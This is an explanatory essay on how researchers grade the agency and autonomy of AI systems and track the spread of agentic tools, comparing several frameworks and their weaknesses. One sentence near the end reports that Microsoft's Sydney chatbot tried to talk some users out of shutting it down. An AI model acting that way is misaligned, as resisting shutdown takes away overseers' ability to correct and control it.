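# Measuring the agency of AI systems and tracking how far agentic systems have spread

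## What is being measured, and why anyone wants to track it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools in a loop to pursue a goal, such as repairing a program or arranging a meeting. AI systems vary widely in agency, the usual name for the degree to which a system pursues goals through its own actions. Some researchers try to grade particular systems by their agency, while others try to track how far agentic systems have spread through work and daily life. Neither group has an agreed unit of measurement, partly because people use the same few words for different things.

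### One request, two systems

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for help because a program's automatic tests have begun to fail. With a chatbot, the programmer pastes in the error message, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) writes back a diagnosis and perhaps some corrected code. The programmer then makes every change to the program, reruns the tests, and comes back if they still fail.

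A coding agent given the same request carries out the intermediate steps itself. *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to the coding agent it builds around its Claude models, lists six steps the agent might take: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The chatbot and the agent may contain the same language model, but the agent also has software that gives the model tools. Without tools, the model can only answer in text.

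A fairly simple loop joins the model to its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request and some standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and converts it into tokens, the small units in which a language model's input and output are counted. The model then produces new tokens, which form either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and puts the longer prompt through the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin calls everything from the user's input to that message one turn. A turn may contain hundreds of tool calls or none, and it may end with the job done or only with a question.

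Sources define "turn" differently. In Anthropic's developer documentation, *Agent loop*, a turn is a single pass through the loop, so a quick question about which files are in a folder can take two or three turns. Bolin would count the same question as one turn. Two companies could therefore publish figures for turns per user that differ by a factor of three for identical behaviour, or by far more on long jobs. Anthropic's own *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Bolin's longer sense when timing the company's agent.

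The coding agent has more agency than the chatbot because it takes more of the steps between goal and result itself. Autonomy is a narrower idea, meaning how far a system acts without human direction or approval. A programmer who makes the coding agent ask before every edit reduces its autonomy, even though the goal, the tools and quite possibly the edits stay the same.

### Why a thermostat counts as an agent

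The best-known definition of an agent is much older than language models. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) apply the word to whatever one can regard as using sensors to take in its surroundings and effectors, the parts it acts with, to change them. A robot perceives through cameras and acts through motors, while a piece of software receives and sends strings of bits.

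A household thermostat meets this definition because it senses the temperature and switches the heater on or off. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from another AI textbook, uses it as an example of an agent with built-in preferences. Russell and Norvig even treat a clock as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing, and a calculator's square-root function as a very simple agent that perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. A chatbot also qualifies, since it takes in typed words and puts out others. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish between the two systems that dealt with the failing tests, and a count of agents based on it would have included every household thermostat long before ChatGPT.

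Russell and Norvig offered the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and warned against using it to divide the world into agents and everything else. Narrower definitions exclude the thermostat but have borderline cases of their own. Anthropic's researchers needed something they could count, so they define an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. This includes a chatbot that runs one small calculation. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) requires the ability to create plans suited to the context in unpredictable environments, so someone has to judge what counts as a plan. The paper treats being an agent as a matter of degree and places systems on a sliding scale.

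*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) also treats agency as a matter of degree. The report came out of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It uses four properties to compare systems. More agentic systems pursue more complex and longer-term goals, operate in more complicated environments, make and revise their own plans, and act directly rather than only advise. In the report's hacking example, a chatbot that suggests tactics to a human hacker scores low on direct action, because it affects the world only through what the human chooses to try. A system that wins a staged hacking contest by itself scores higher. One that plans and carries out a real intrusion from a single high-level instruction scores high on all four properties.

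By the same test, a thermostat scores high on direct action, since nobody has to approve each time it switches the heater on or off, and very low on the other three. This is a good reason not to treat autonomy as a measure of agency as a whole. Russell and Norvig use "autonomous" in a stronger sense, for behaviour that a system's own experience determines, but in most current work on AI agents the word means only freedom from human direction. Later frameworks divide agency differently. Some include breadth of ability, but that is better measured separately, as is practical usefulness.

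### Four levels of measurement

Even with the terms fixed, one can look for agency in four different places: the model, the product, the deployment and the population.

Model-level measurements cover what a language model can do, and what it tends to do, once it has tools. Most of the evidence comes from tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model current in early 2026, had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Tendencies matter too, because a model that often stops to ask a question will act less independently than an equally able one that carries on.

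The product is the model together with the tools and permissions its makers have built around it. Tools determine what an agent can access. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that ChatGPT cannot read a user's Google Drive until the user enables a suitable tool. Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that autonomy depends instead on how someone has configured the system. For example, in manual mode, Claude Code asks before editing files or running commands. In automatic mode, a classifier, a separate program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Recent versions start in automatic mode by default. Changing the default in this way raises the autonomy of every session whose user leaves the setting alone, without any change to the model.

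Deployment concerns how much freedom users actually give an agent. One firm may have its staff approve every command, while another lets the same agent run overnight. Anthropic's researchers therefore treat autonomy as something that emerges from a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product.

The last thing to measure is the population, meaning how many people and organisations use agentic systems and how much they use them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage records, reports that the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026.

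A trend at one of these levels need not appear at another. METR's figure of nearly five hours is the time a person would need for the task. Anthropic instead timed the agent, which may work much faster, and found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and that only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. The ratio between the two organizations' figures therefore means very little. Changes over time are more informative. From October 2025 to January 2026, the very longest turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median hardly changed.

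Anthropic's explanation is that the product was gaining users quickly and that new users give the agent less latitude. This effect can be large. Suppose 100 experienced users average ten minutes a turn, and 300 beginners join who average one minute. If everyone takes the same number of turns, the overall average drops from ten minutes to three and a quarter. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that autonomy was falling, even though nobody had become more cautious and the number of people using agents had quadrupled.

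The opposite error, mistaking what a model can do for what people let it do, is probably more common. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

### Spread, depth and proxies

Agentic AI can grow in spread, which is how many people, firms or tasks involve agentic systems, or in depth, which is how much independent action the systems take each time someone uses them. An office where every employee asks an agent to rename some files once a month has wide spread but little depth, while an office where only one engineer uses an agent, but gives it day-long jobs, has little spread but great depth.

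Johnston and colleagues' data show how much measures of spread and depth can differ. Among people with personal accounts who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex, but it accounted for 16.5% of the output tokens these people generated across the two products. These figures imply that the average Codex user generated at least about twenty times as many tokens in Codex as the average ChatGPT user did in ChatGPT. The token share reflects depth more than spread, but it also rises when people use the agent more often for jobs of the same size. The number of tool calls in a turn, or the turn's length, would measure depth more directly.

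Turn length is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. No one can directly observe how independently agents work across millions of sessions, but a computer can time their turns. Anthropic uses turn length as a proxy for autonomy but calls it imperfect. Longer turns may mean that users are trusting the agent with larger jobs, but the same job takes less time if the model is faster or if the agent splits the work among several copies of itself running at once. Anthropic released a mode of one model that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating output, that mode would cut it to 18 minutes. Autonomy as measured by turn length would then fall sharply, even though the user had given the agent just as much freedom as before.

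Tool use also has weaknesses as a proxy for agency. Johnston and colleagues note that some simple conversations involve tool calls, while some agentic work needs few tools.

### Who wants a trend line

At CSET's workshop in May 2024, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Toner and colleagues concluded that agents were not yet particularly useful. They still called for better measurement, because nobody could tell how quickly agents would improve or how quickly people would adopt them, and tracking both over time would make it easier to anticipate changes and prepare for them.

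The report proposed better tests, since most evaluations examined only a model's output and left out the interaction with an environment that makes a system an agent. It also proposed collecting data that no test of a model could supply, about the world the agents enter, much as ecologists monitor pollutants in the environment while manufacturers track what leaves their plants. It suggests figures on job losses in exposed sectors, surveys of adoption, the share of web traffic that comes from agents, aggregate usage data from developers, and how much AI companies use agents to automate their own research.

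Demand for measurement has since grown. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop that the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, held with two universities in October 2025. Their premise is that "we cannot govern what we cannot measure", because without sound measurement, policymakers, developers and the organisations that deploy agents cannot assess risks or choose safeguards. They also think that arguing over whether a system qualifies as agentic distracts from better questions, such as what it can do and how it fails. That is a fair objection to ranking systems by a single agency score, but a weaker objection to tracking a trend, since anyone who counts agents over several years has to adopt a rule for what to count and keep to it, even if the rule is rough.

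The main reason for governments to track AI agents is risk. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users cede control. If they are right, tracking autonomy also helps track exposure to harm, though they base the argument on a review of products and earlier writing and did not measure the relationship. Stein adds that many agents run on the same few models, so one fault could affect all of them at once. As part of a trial with the UK government's financial authorities, Stein tracked published tools that let agents carry out financial transactions.

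Economists such as Johnston and colleagues want to know how agents change the way people work, so they study what work people hand over and how much of it the agents carry out, as well as whether people use agents at all. Companies cannot learn from pre-release tests how customers will behave after release, so Anthropic recommends that developers invest in monitoring. The companies that sell agents also hold the most detailed records of their use, so outsiders depend largely on what those companies choose to publish.

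That dependence is greatest for the last item on CSET's list, the automation of research inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites figures that Anthropic released voluntarily: Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it, and works fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. Because 26% is an overall share, AI could still lead every task in particular lines of research. The paper therefore proposes that companies report the level of automation for each category of task and flag any such line of research.

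## Frameworks that break agency into dimensions and levels

Researchers who grade AI systems by agency usually split agency into several dimensions, and many then divide each dimension into levels. The frameworks overlap a good deal, but they differ over whether to count what a system can do, what its makers designed it to do, or what people allow it to do. This choice can change which of two ordinary products ranks as more agentic.

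### What the frameworks count

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) sets no threshold for agency, but treats a system as more agentic the more it shows four characteristics, particularly in combination. Several later frameworks build on this list. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective. Long-term planning covers making decisions that depend on one another over time and predicting far ahead.

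Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the searching and reading itself. The user no longer needs to say which papers are relevant, and they point out that the user may no longer be able to specify this.

In this scheme, autonomy comes closest to directness of impact. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues deny that they have agency, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they make. This fits poorly with the paper's view that agency comes in degrees, which implies that the robots should have a little agency rather than none. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, uses the same four properties and requires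 a combination of them "to some significant degree", but does not define "significant".

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from OpenAI, uses the word "agenticness" and divides it differently, into four components: the complexity of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of the environments in which it can achieve them, its adaptability to unexpected circumstances, and independent execution, or how far it can do all this with little supervision. A program that plays every board game expertly copes with more complex environments than one that plays only chess. A car that drives itself in some circumstances has more independent execution than one that needs a driver throughout.

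The OpenAI list puts much more weight on success than Chan and colleagues' list does. An agent that plans at length, acts without supervision and doggedly pursues one objective, but nearly always fails, would rate highly on three of the four characteristics in Chan and colleagues' list and poorly on almost everything in the OpenAI list. Shavit and colleagues call agenticness distinct from performance and from generality, but their goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system can achieve, and their independent execution includes reliability.

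In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define levels from 0 to 5 for four dimensions, including autonomy, goal complexity and generality. On autonomy, a system at A.0 acts only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight. On goal complexity, the levels rise from having no goal to pursuing a single goal directly (GC.1), breaking a goal into subgoals (GC.3) and generating new goals without limit (GC.5). Generality ranges from a single speciality, such as one game, to all human cognitive tasks.

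The remaining dimension, efficacy, is a system's power to change its surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine two scales to rate it. One is how much the system can change (nothing, a little, a fair amount or nearly everything), and the other is where it acts (in a simulation, in the real world but only through people, or directly in the physical world). Slight impact in a simulation is rated E.1, and each step up either scale adds one. Complete control of a simulation, moderate impact through people, and slight impact on physical objects are therefore all rated E.3.

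They offer the grid as a heuristic and expect its weightings to need adjustment. A bigger difficulty is that the grid has no obvious place for software that acts on other software. An agent that deletes a company's database acts without a human go-between, but it doesn't handle any tangible object.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions. Simple chatbots don't meet these requirements. Bent grades systems that do as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and temporal coherence (consistent operation over time with the help of memory).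 A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, qualifies as an agent. It is intermediate on autonomy and temporal coherence because it stores a map and returns to its charger on its own, but it only reaches the threshold grade on environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour, and is weakest on learning and adaptation.

Bent describes these gradings as illustrative and calls for proper measurements. *Defining AI Agents*, the 2026 compendium by Mia Lassiter and Bent, collects candidate measures for each dimension. For autonomy, it includes the human intervention rate, which is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in, and the number of interventions per step. The choice between them affects whether an agent that moves on to longer tasks appears more autonomous. If a supervisor steps in exactly once per task and tasks grow from five steps to 500, the intervention rate stays at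 100%, while interventions per step fall from 0.2 to 0.002.

Other metrics in the compendium have less to do with agency. For example, the metrics for learning and adaptation include cost, delay and the number of tokens used, so a system could score better by becoming cheaper to run, without improving at learning or adapting.

In the philosophical article *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) builds an "agency profile" from goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Acting for reasons has no counterpart in the other frameworks and would be the hardest to measure. A log can show that an agent reran some tests after editing a file, but deciding whether it did so for a reason requires a theory of reasons. Including this dimension makes more sense given that Dung hopes the account will help clarify, among other things, whether agency can contribute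 to the moral status of non-human beings.

| What is counted | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without human direction | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Dealing with surroundings | Directness of impact | Environmental complexity | Efficacy | Environmental interaction | Direct impact |
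| Goals and plans | Goal-directedness; long-term planning | Goal complexity | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour | Goal-directedness; long-term planning |
| Coping with gaps and surprises | Underspecification | Adaptability | Part of goal complexity | Learning and adaptation | None |
| Found in one framework only | None | None | Generality as a separate dimension | Temporal coherence | Acting for reasons |

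Autonomy is the obvious candidate for a common scale because every framework includes something close to it, but its definition varies. Bent stresses recovery from errors, for example, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at how many tasks a system performs without its principal.

### Ladders of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation. At level 0, a person does all the driving. A level 1 car has one automated system to assist the driver, and a level 2 car combines several, though the driver must remain engaged. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver under specified conditions, and a level 5 car needs no driver anywhere.

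The scale works for cars partly because they all do the same job. Engineers can list the functions involved in driving and check whether the driver or the car performs each one. No such list exists for AI agents in general, so "all tasks" in the definition of A.5 has to mean all the tasks someone has given the system. A program with one trivial task could then reach the top level more easily than a system that runs most of a laboratory.

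*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids this problem by grading the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and illustrates five levels with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand.
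- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's output or take over at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the research but asks which areas to explore further. The user can comment and request changes but may have no means of taking control.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs something like a password or a signature on a consequential step.
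- At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The model, tools and request are the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can use only a calculator but processes figures all day, unsupervised in the background, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that can use many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

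Feng and colleagues define autonomy as separate from ability, but their proposed test doesn't quite separate the two. An agent first attempts a set of benchmark tasks without help from a user. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the user becomes more involved in each round until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. Almost any agent would reach level 5 on easy tasks, but the same agent might drop to level 2 on hard ones with no change to its design. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is useful to know but closer to ability than to autonomy.

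### What a system does between tasks

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) also scores what a system does when nobody is using it, whereas the user's role describes an agent only during a task. The scale has seven dimensions: thinking without a prompt; temporal persistence (keeping a memory and an identity between sessions); responding to the surroundings and using tools; social agency (such as contacting people first); creative work; self-awareness; and goal-setting. Each has levels from 0 to 5. A system at level 1 reacts only to explicit triggers, at level 2 it follows rules or schedules, and at level 3 it adapts to context. At level 4 it starts activities from its own internal state, and at level 5 it sets and revises its own goals.

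Every dimension gets one score for active use and another, called ambient, for idle periods. To get an ambient score of 4, a system must pass what Presgraves calls the Idle-Gap Test. The rater removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does anything. If it does nothing, its ambient score can be at most 3, however sophisticated its work is during a task.

Presgraves applied the scale to six systems and averaged the seven scores in each band:

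| System | Type | Active average | Ambient average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | AI companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | Task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | Task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | Task agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | Consumer assistant | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | Consumer assistant | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The top score deserves little confidence. Presgraves, an independent researcher, did all the scoring and also developed Airi. The assessment of Airi draws on about eleven months of interaction, while the other five rely on public documentation, published system prompts and observed product behaviour. Presgraves discloses all this and calls the scores for the other five systems provisional.

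Airi's ambient score also depends on how a rater classifies the internal timer that periodically wakes the system. Presgraves argues that the timer only gives Airi computing time, because Airi's internal state determines what it does once awake. A rater who regarded the timer as an ordinary schedule would cap the affected dimensions at level 2. If the cap applied to all six of Airi's ambient 4s, its average would fall from 3.86 to about 2.1, not far above Hermes Agent's.

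The finding about the task agents is easier to believe because readers can check it against the products' documentation. While idle, Claude Code and Manus do only what users have scheduled, and Hermes Agent runs a nightly cycle of self-improvement. Without these triggers, none of them does anything. The choice of dimensions also affects their averages. All three score 1 for social agency in active use, partly because they don't contact people unprompted, which few programmers would want a coding agent to do.

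The two bands can also rank the same pair of products differently. Claude Code is well ahead of ChatGPT in active use, but ChatGPT has the higher ambient score because of features such as overnight research that runs on a fixed daily cycle.

### A coding agent and a customer-service bot

Two hypothetical systems at an online shop help show where the frameworks differ. One is a coding agent like the one that dealt with the failing tests, set to ask a programmer before each edit or command. The other is a returns bot that reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's rules, and refunds anything up to $50 without asking anyone. It passes larger claims to the staff.

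| Framework | Dimension | Coding agent | Returns bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification | High | Low |
| | Directness of impact | Low | High |
| | Goal-directedness | High | Medium |
| | Long-term planning | Medium | Low |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | A.2 | A.4 |
| | Efficacy | E.3 | E.2 |
| | Goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.2 |
| | Generality | G.3 | G.1 |
| Feng and colleagues | User's role | Level 2, collaborator | Level 4, approver |

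These placements are judgements, and another rater could move several of them by a level. The coding agent gets A.2 because the programmer has to stay engaged throughout. The bot gets A.4 because it completes every step by itself in the circumstances the shop has specified, and people handle all other cases. The bot's efficacy level is the least certain. Its refunds are small, but it issues them directly, so they are neither effects that pass through people nor effects on physical objects. The bot gets E.2 if the refunds are treated as effects that pass through people, and E.3 if they are treated as physical effects.

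Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer. The customer supplies an order number if the bot needs one and otherwise waits, much like an approver. The programmer, by contrast, can edit the same files as the coding agent or take over the job entirely.

The coding agent leads on three of the four dimensions in each of the first two frameworks, and the bot leads in the third. But the ratings on individual dimensions are consistent. All three frameworks put the bot ahead on freedom from human direction, and the two that consider goals or planning put the coding agent ahead on those. The overall order reverses in the third because Feng and colleagues grade only autonomy. If the programmer switched the coding agent to a mode in which it rarely asks permission, most of the bot's advantage would disappear.

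Bent's minimum requirements might exclude the bot, since it follows a fixed procedure and plans very little. An agent census based on those requirements would then omit it, even if it issued thousands of refunds a day without human approval.

### Why the levels cannot simply be averaged

Averaging the levels in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework, leaving out generality because it concerns breadth, ranks the coding agent above the bot, but may not settle which has more agency. The coding agent has levels 2, 3 and 4, an average of 3, while the bot has levels 4, 2 and 2, an average of about 2.7.

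But the numbers only put the levels in order. Nothing in the definitions makes the step from A.3 to A.4 the same size as the step from A.2 to A.3, let alone the same size as a step in goal complexity. One could just as well number the autonomy levels 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps their order but raises the bot's average to 4 and leaves the coding agent's at 3.

The choice of weights causes the same problem. An average gives each dimension equal importance, but a regulator worried about unsupervised action might reasonably count autonomy twice. With the original numbering, doing so also puts the bot ahead, by 3 to 2.75. Presgraves warns that the averages assume equal gaps and equal weights, which nobody has established, and regards the scores on separate dimensions as more meaningful. The efficacy grid has the same weakness, though less visibly, because it adds a rank for impact to a rank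 for environment.

Dimensions also affect each other. According to Bent, a system that keeps better track of the past can model its environment better and learn more effectively. An average across dimensions could therefore count one improvement in memory three times.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, advise against ranking agents on one scale. They picture each agent as a point in a space of seven dimensions, which include representing the environment, forming expectations and learning when those expectations fail. A sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner both have low profiles across these dimensions, but their abilities differ. The larva can swim towards light and dodge immediate threats but cannot plan, while the vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room. Asking which of them has more agency overall is not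 very informative.

Some systems can be ranked without a single scale. If one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension, and higher on at least one, it ranks higher whatever the weights or the spacing of the levels. In Presgraves' active scores, Siri ranks above ChatGPT in this way. Claude Code scores higher than Siri on four dimensions but lower on temporal persistence, so someone who cared mainly about memory could reverse their order. Airi scores at least as high as every other system on every dimension in both bands, so its lead depends on the accuracy of the scores but not on the averaging method.

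One can also track a trend by counting the systems that reach a given level on a given dimension, for example by reporting the share of products at A.3 or above. This uses only the order of the levels, but it requires raters to apply the definitions the same way each year, and few of these frameworks come with evidence that they would. Presgraves says nobody knows how closely independent raters would agree.

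### The objection that agency is not a quantity

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, think that grading models by their agency is based on a mistake. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to others, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings. They criticise Chan and colleagues and Shavit and colleagues for treating it as a property a system has by itself, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for adopting such definitions uncritically. They consider it nonsensical to say that this property is increasing. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

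One of their reasons is that observers disagree. In a study they cite, some people who talked with the same kind of chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not. Another reason is their view of agency, which they divide into flexibility (controlling one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react) and accountability (praise and blame, rights and duties). They doubt that current AI agents have much accountability, and ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a present and expect one in return.

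They also suspect that the language of agency helps companies deflect blame for a failure onto the "agent" they sold. Chan and colleagues share the concern about blame but still chose to speak of agency, partly to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do, which could lead people to overlook harms. They keep agency separate from responsibility, since an employer can be liable for harm an employee causes.

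Much of this dispute is about how to define agency. If agency includes accountability, no test of a model can measure it, because accountability depends on how other people respond. But a test can examine flexibility, such as whether a system can compose a plan or carry one out unaided, and people's opinions of the system don't alter the result. So the objection is a good reason not to call such results a measurement of a model's agency, but it doesn't make the results meaningless.

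One possible answer to the complaint about looking for agency inside the model is to measure deployments instead. A deployment is an arrangement between people and software, and researchers can count facts about it, such as who approves an agent's actions, what the agent has permission to do and how often someone steps in. Some of the frameworks already partly take this approach. Feng and colleagues grade the role of the user, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that a system's profile changes with its tools and its deployment.

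The reply doesn't address accountability, however. Shavit and colleagues mention an agent that makes medical diagnoses. In a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor using it, while in an app marketed as a personal diagnostic tool, more may fall on the app's developer. The two deployments could produce identical logs, with the same tool calls and number of interventions, and still differ in who is accountable, which is what matters most to Timaite and Castelle.

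To capture that difference, researchers would have to record how people and institutions treat the systems. Timaite and Castelle note that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate, which they regard as a form of social licence for a limited kind of agency. Researchers could count such licences, or ask people whom they would blame when an agent fails. These figures might well move differently from intervention rates, since a government can license a system that people still supervise closely, and users can stop supervising one that no authority has approved. Deployment records therefore measure autonomy, which is enough for anyone who wants to know how much people let AI systems do unsupervised, but they don't measure agency in the sociologists' sense.

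## Telling agency apart from practicality and domain generality

In the spring of 2023, programmers began running language models in loops that let the model choose its own next step. The best known of these programs, AutoGPT, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to split a user's goal into subtasks, work through them with web searches and files, and decide what to do next. It needed little direction, but it often got stuck repeating searches, which added to the user's GPT-4 bill, and few people got finished work out of it. ChatGPT did nothing between messages, yet millions of people found it useful.

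AutoGPT had more agency than ChatGPT but was less practical. A practical system does useful work reliably and cheaply enough to be worth using. The two programs hardly differed in domain generality, the range of tasks and settings in which a system can work, because both ran on OpenAI's general-purpose models.

Practicality and generality both depend on a standard that someone has to choose. Whether a system is worth using depends on the job and on what the alternative costs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Morris and colleagues' definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. ChatGPT covers law, cookery and software if the target is a passable answer, but far less if the target is a professional's work. Anyone who tracks generality over several years therefore has to keep the target fixed.

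### Five systems compared

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four real systems on their four scales, each of which runs from 0 to 5. The systems include AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, and Waymo, a self-driving taxi.

| Scale | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
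| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

A system can gain generality without gaining autonomy, and vice versa. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same level of autonomy. AlphaGo picks its moves without help, though people start and end the games, and Claude carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. But AlphaGo can only play Go, while Claude works in many fields. ChatGPT-3.5 is as general as Claude but lower on everything else, including autonomy. Waymo has the most autonomy of the four, since it drives through traffic and only occasionally asks a remote person for help, but it can only drive.

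ChatGPT-3.5's goal complexity score of GC.3 looks wrong. GC.3 is the level for systems that break a complex goal into subgoals, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning needed to break complex requests into subtasks. They give it GC.3 because it responds sensibly to a range of complicated requests, which is closer to generality than to goal complexity. The score also places ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo, which plans many moves ahead to win.

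The profiles have no score for practicality. AutoGPT would probably get A.3 and GC.3, because those levels concern acting independently and pursuing subgoals, and it did both. It would tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far more useful. A system can be both highly autonomous and practical, as Waymo is, or very practical with almost no agency, like a spell-checker.

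An experiment by METR comes close to holding autonomy fixed while practicality varies. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six AI models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each model worked on its own, started from the same highly optimised program, and could spend up to $10,000 a run. METR estimated that human contributors had needed about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on the AI or on a person would produce the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget.

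The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the program by about 1% and 1.5%. METR regards the human cost as very uncertain, so the dollar figures could change substantially. The difference between the models is still informative, because all six had the same freedom to act and some produced nothing worth paying for, though they may have used that freedom differently.

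### The prediction that capable AI would have to be agentic

Before language models, many people who worried about advanced AI expected generality and agency to arrive together. They thought a system that did well in many fields would have to pursue goals in the world. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI could instead remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it.

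After GPT-4's release, commenters on one online forum revisited the dispute, and one judged both sides "fairly wrong". Single systems had become useful for many more things than the tool camp would have predicted, but they were also extremely non-agentic, which surprised the commenter, who had expected such general ability to require agency. After rereading Karnofsky, though, the commenter found that his argument was narrower and had held up better. He had mainly denied that AI must be agentic, and so far it wasn't, although there was plenty of time for that to change.

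Others doubted that the models were so passive. One pointed out that they learn by predicting what humans write, and humans are quite agentic. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk some users out of having it shut down. The reply was that GPT-4 might be more agentic than a rock, but it was less agentic than one would expect of a system that could pass a law school entrance test. Safety testers had needed to coax it through tasks it seemed able to do.

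The older prediction combined two claims. The first was that general ability requires agency. ChatGPT is good evidence against this, at least at the level of ability it had in 2023. The second was that people would turn capable tools into agents because agents are more useful. This claim looks much better now that AI companies sell coding agents built on the same kind of model as their chatbots. But it is a claim about incentives, so it allows for a general system that nobody has given any tools.

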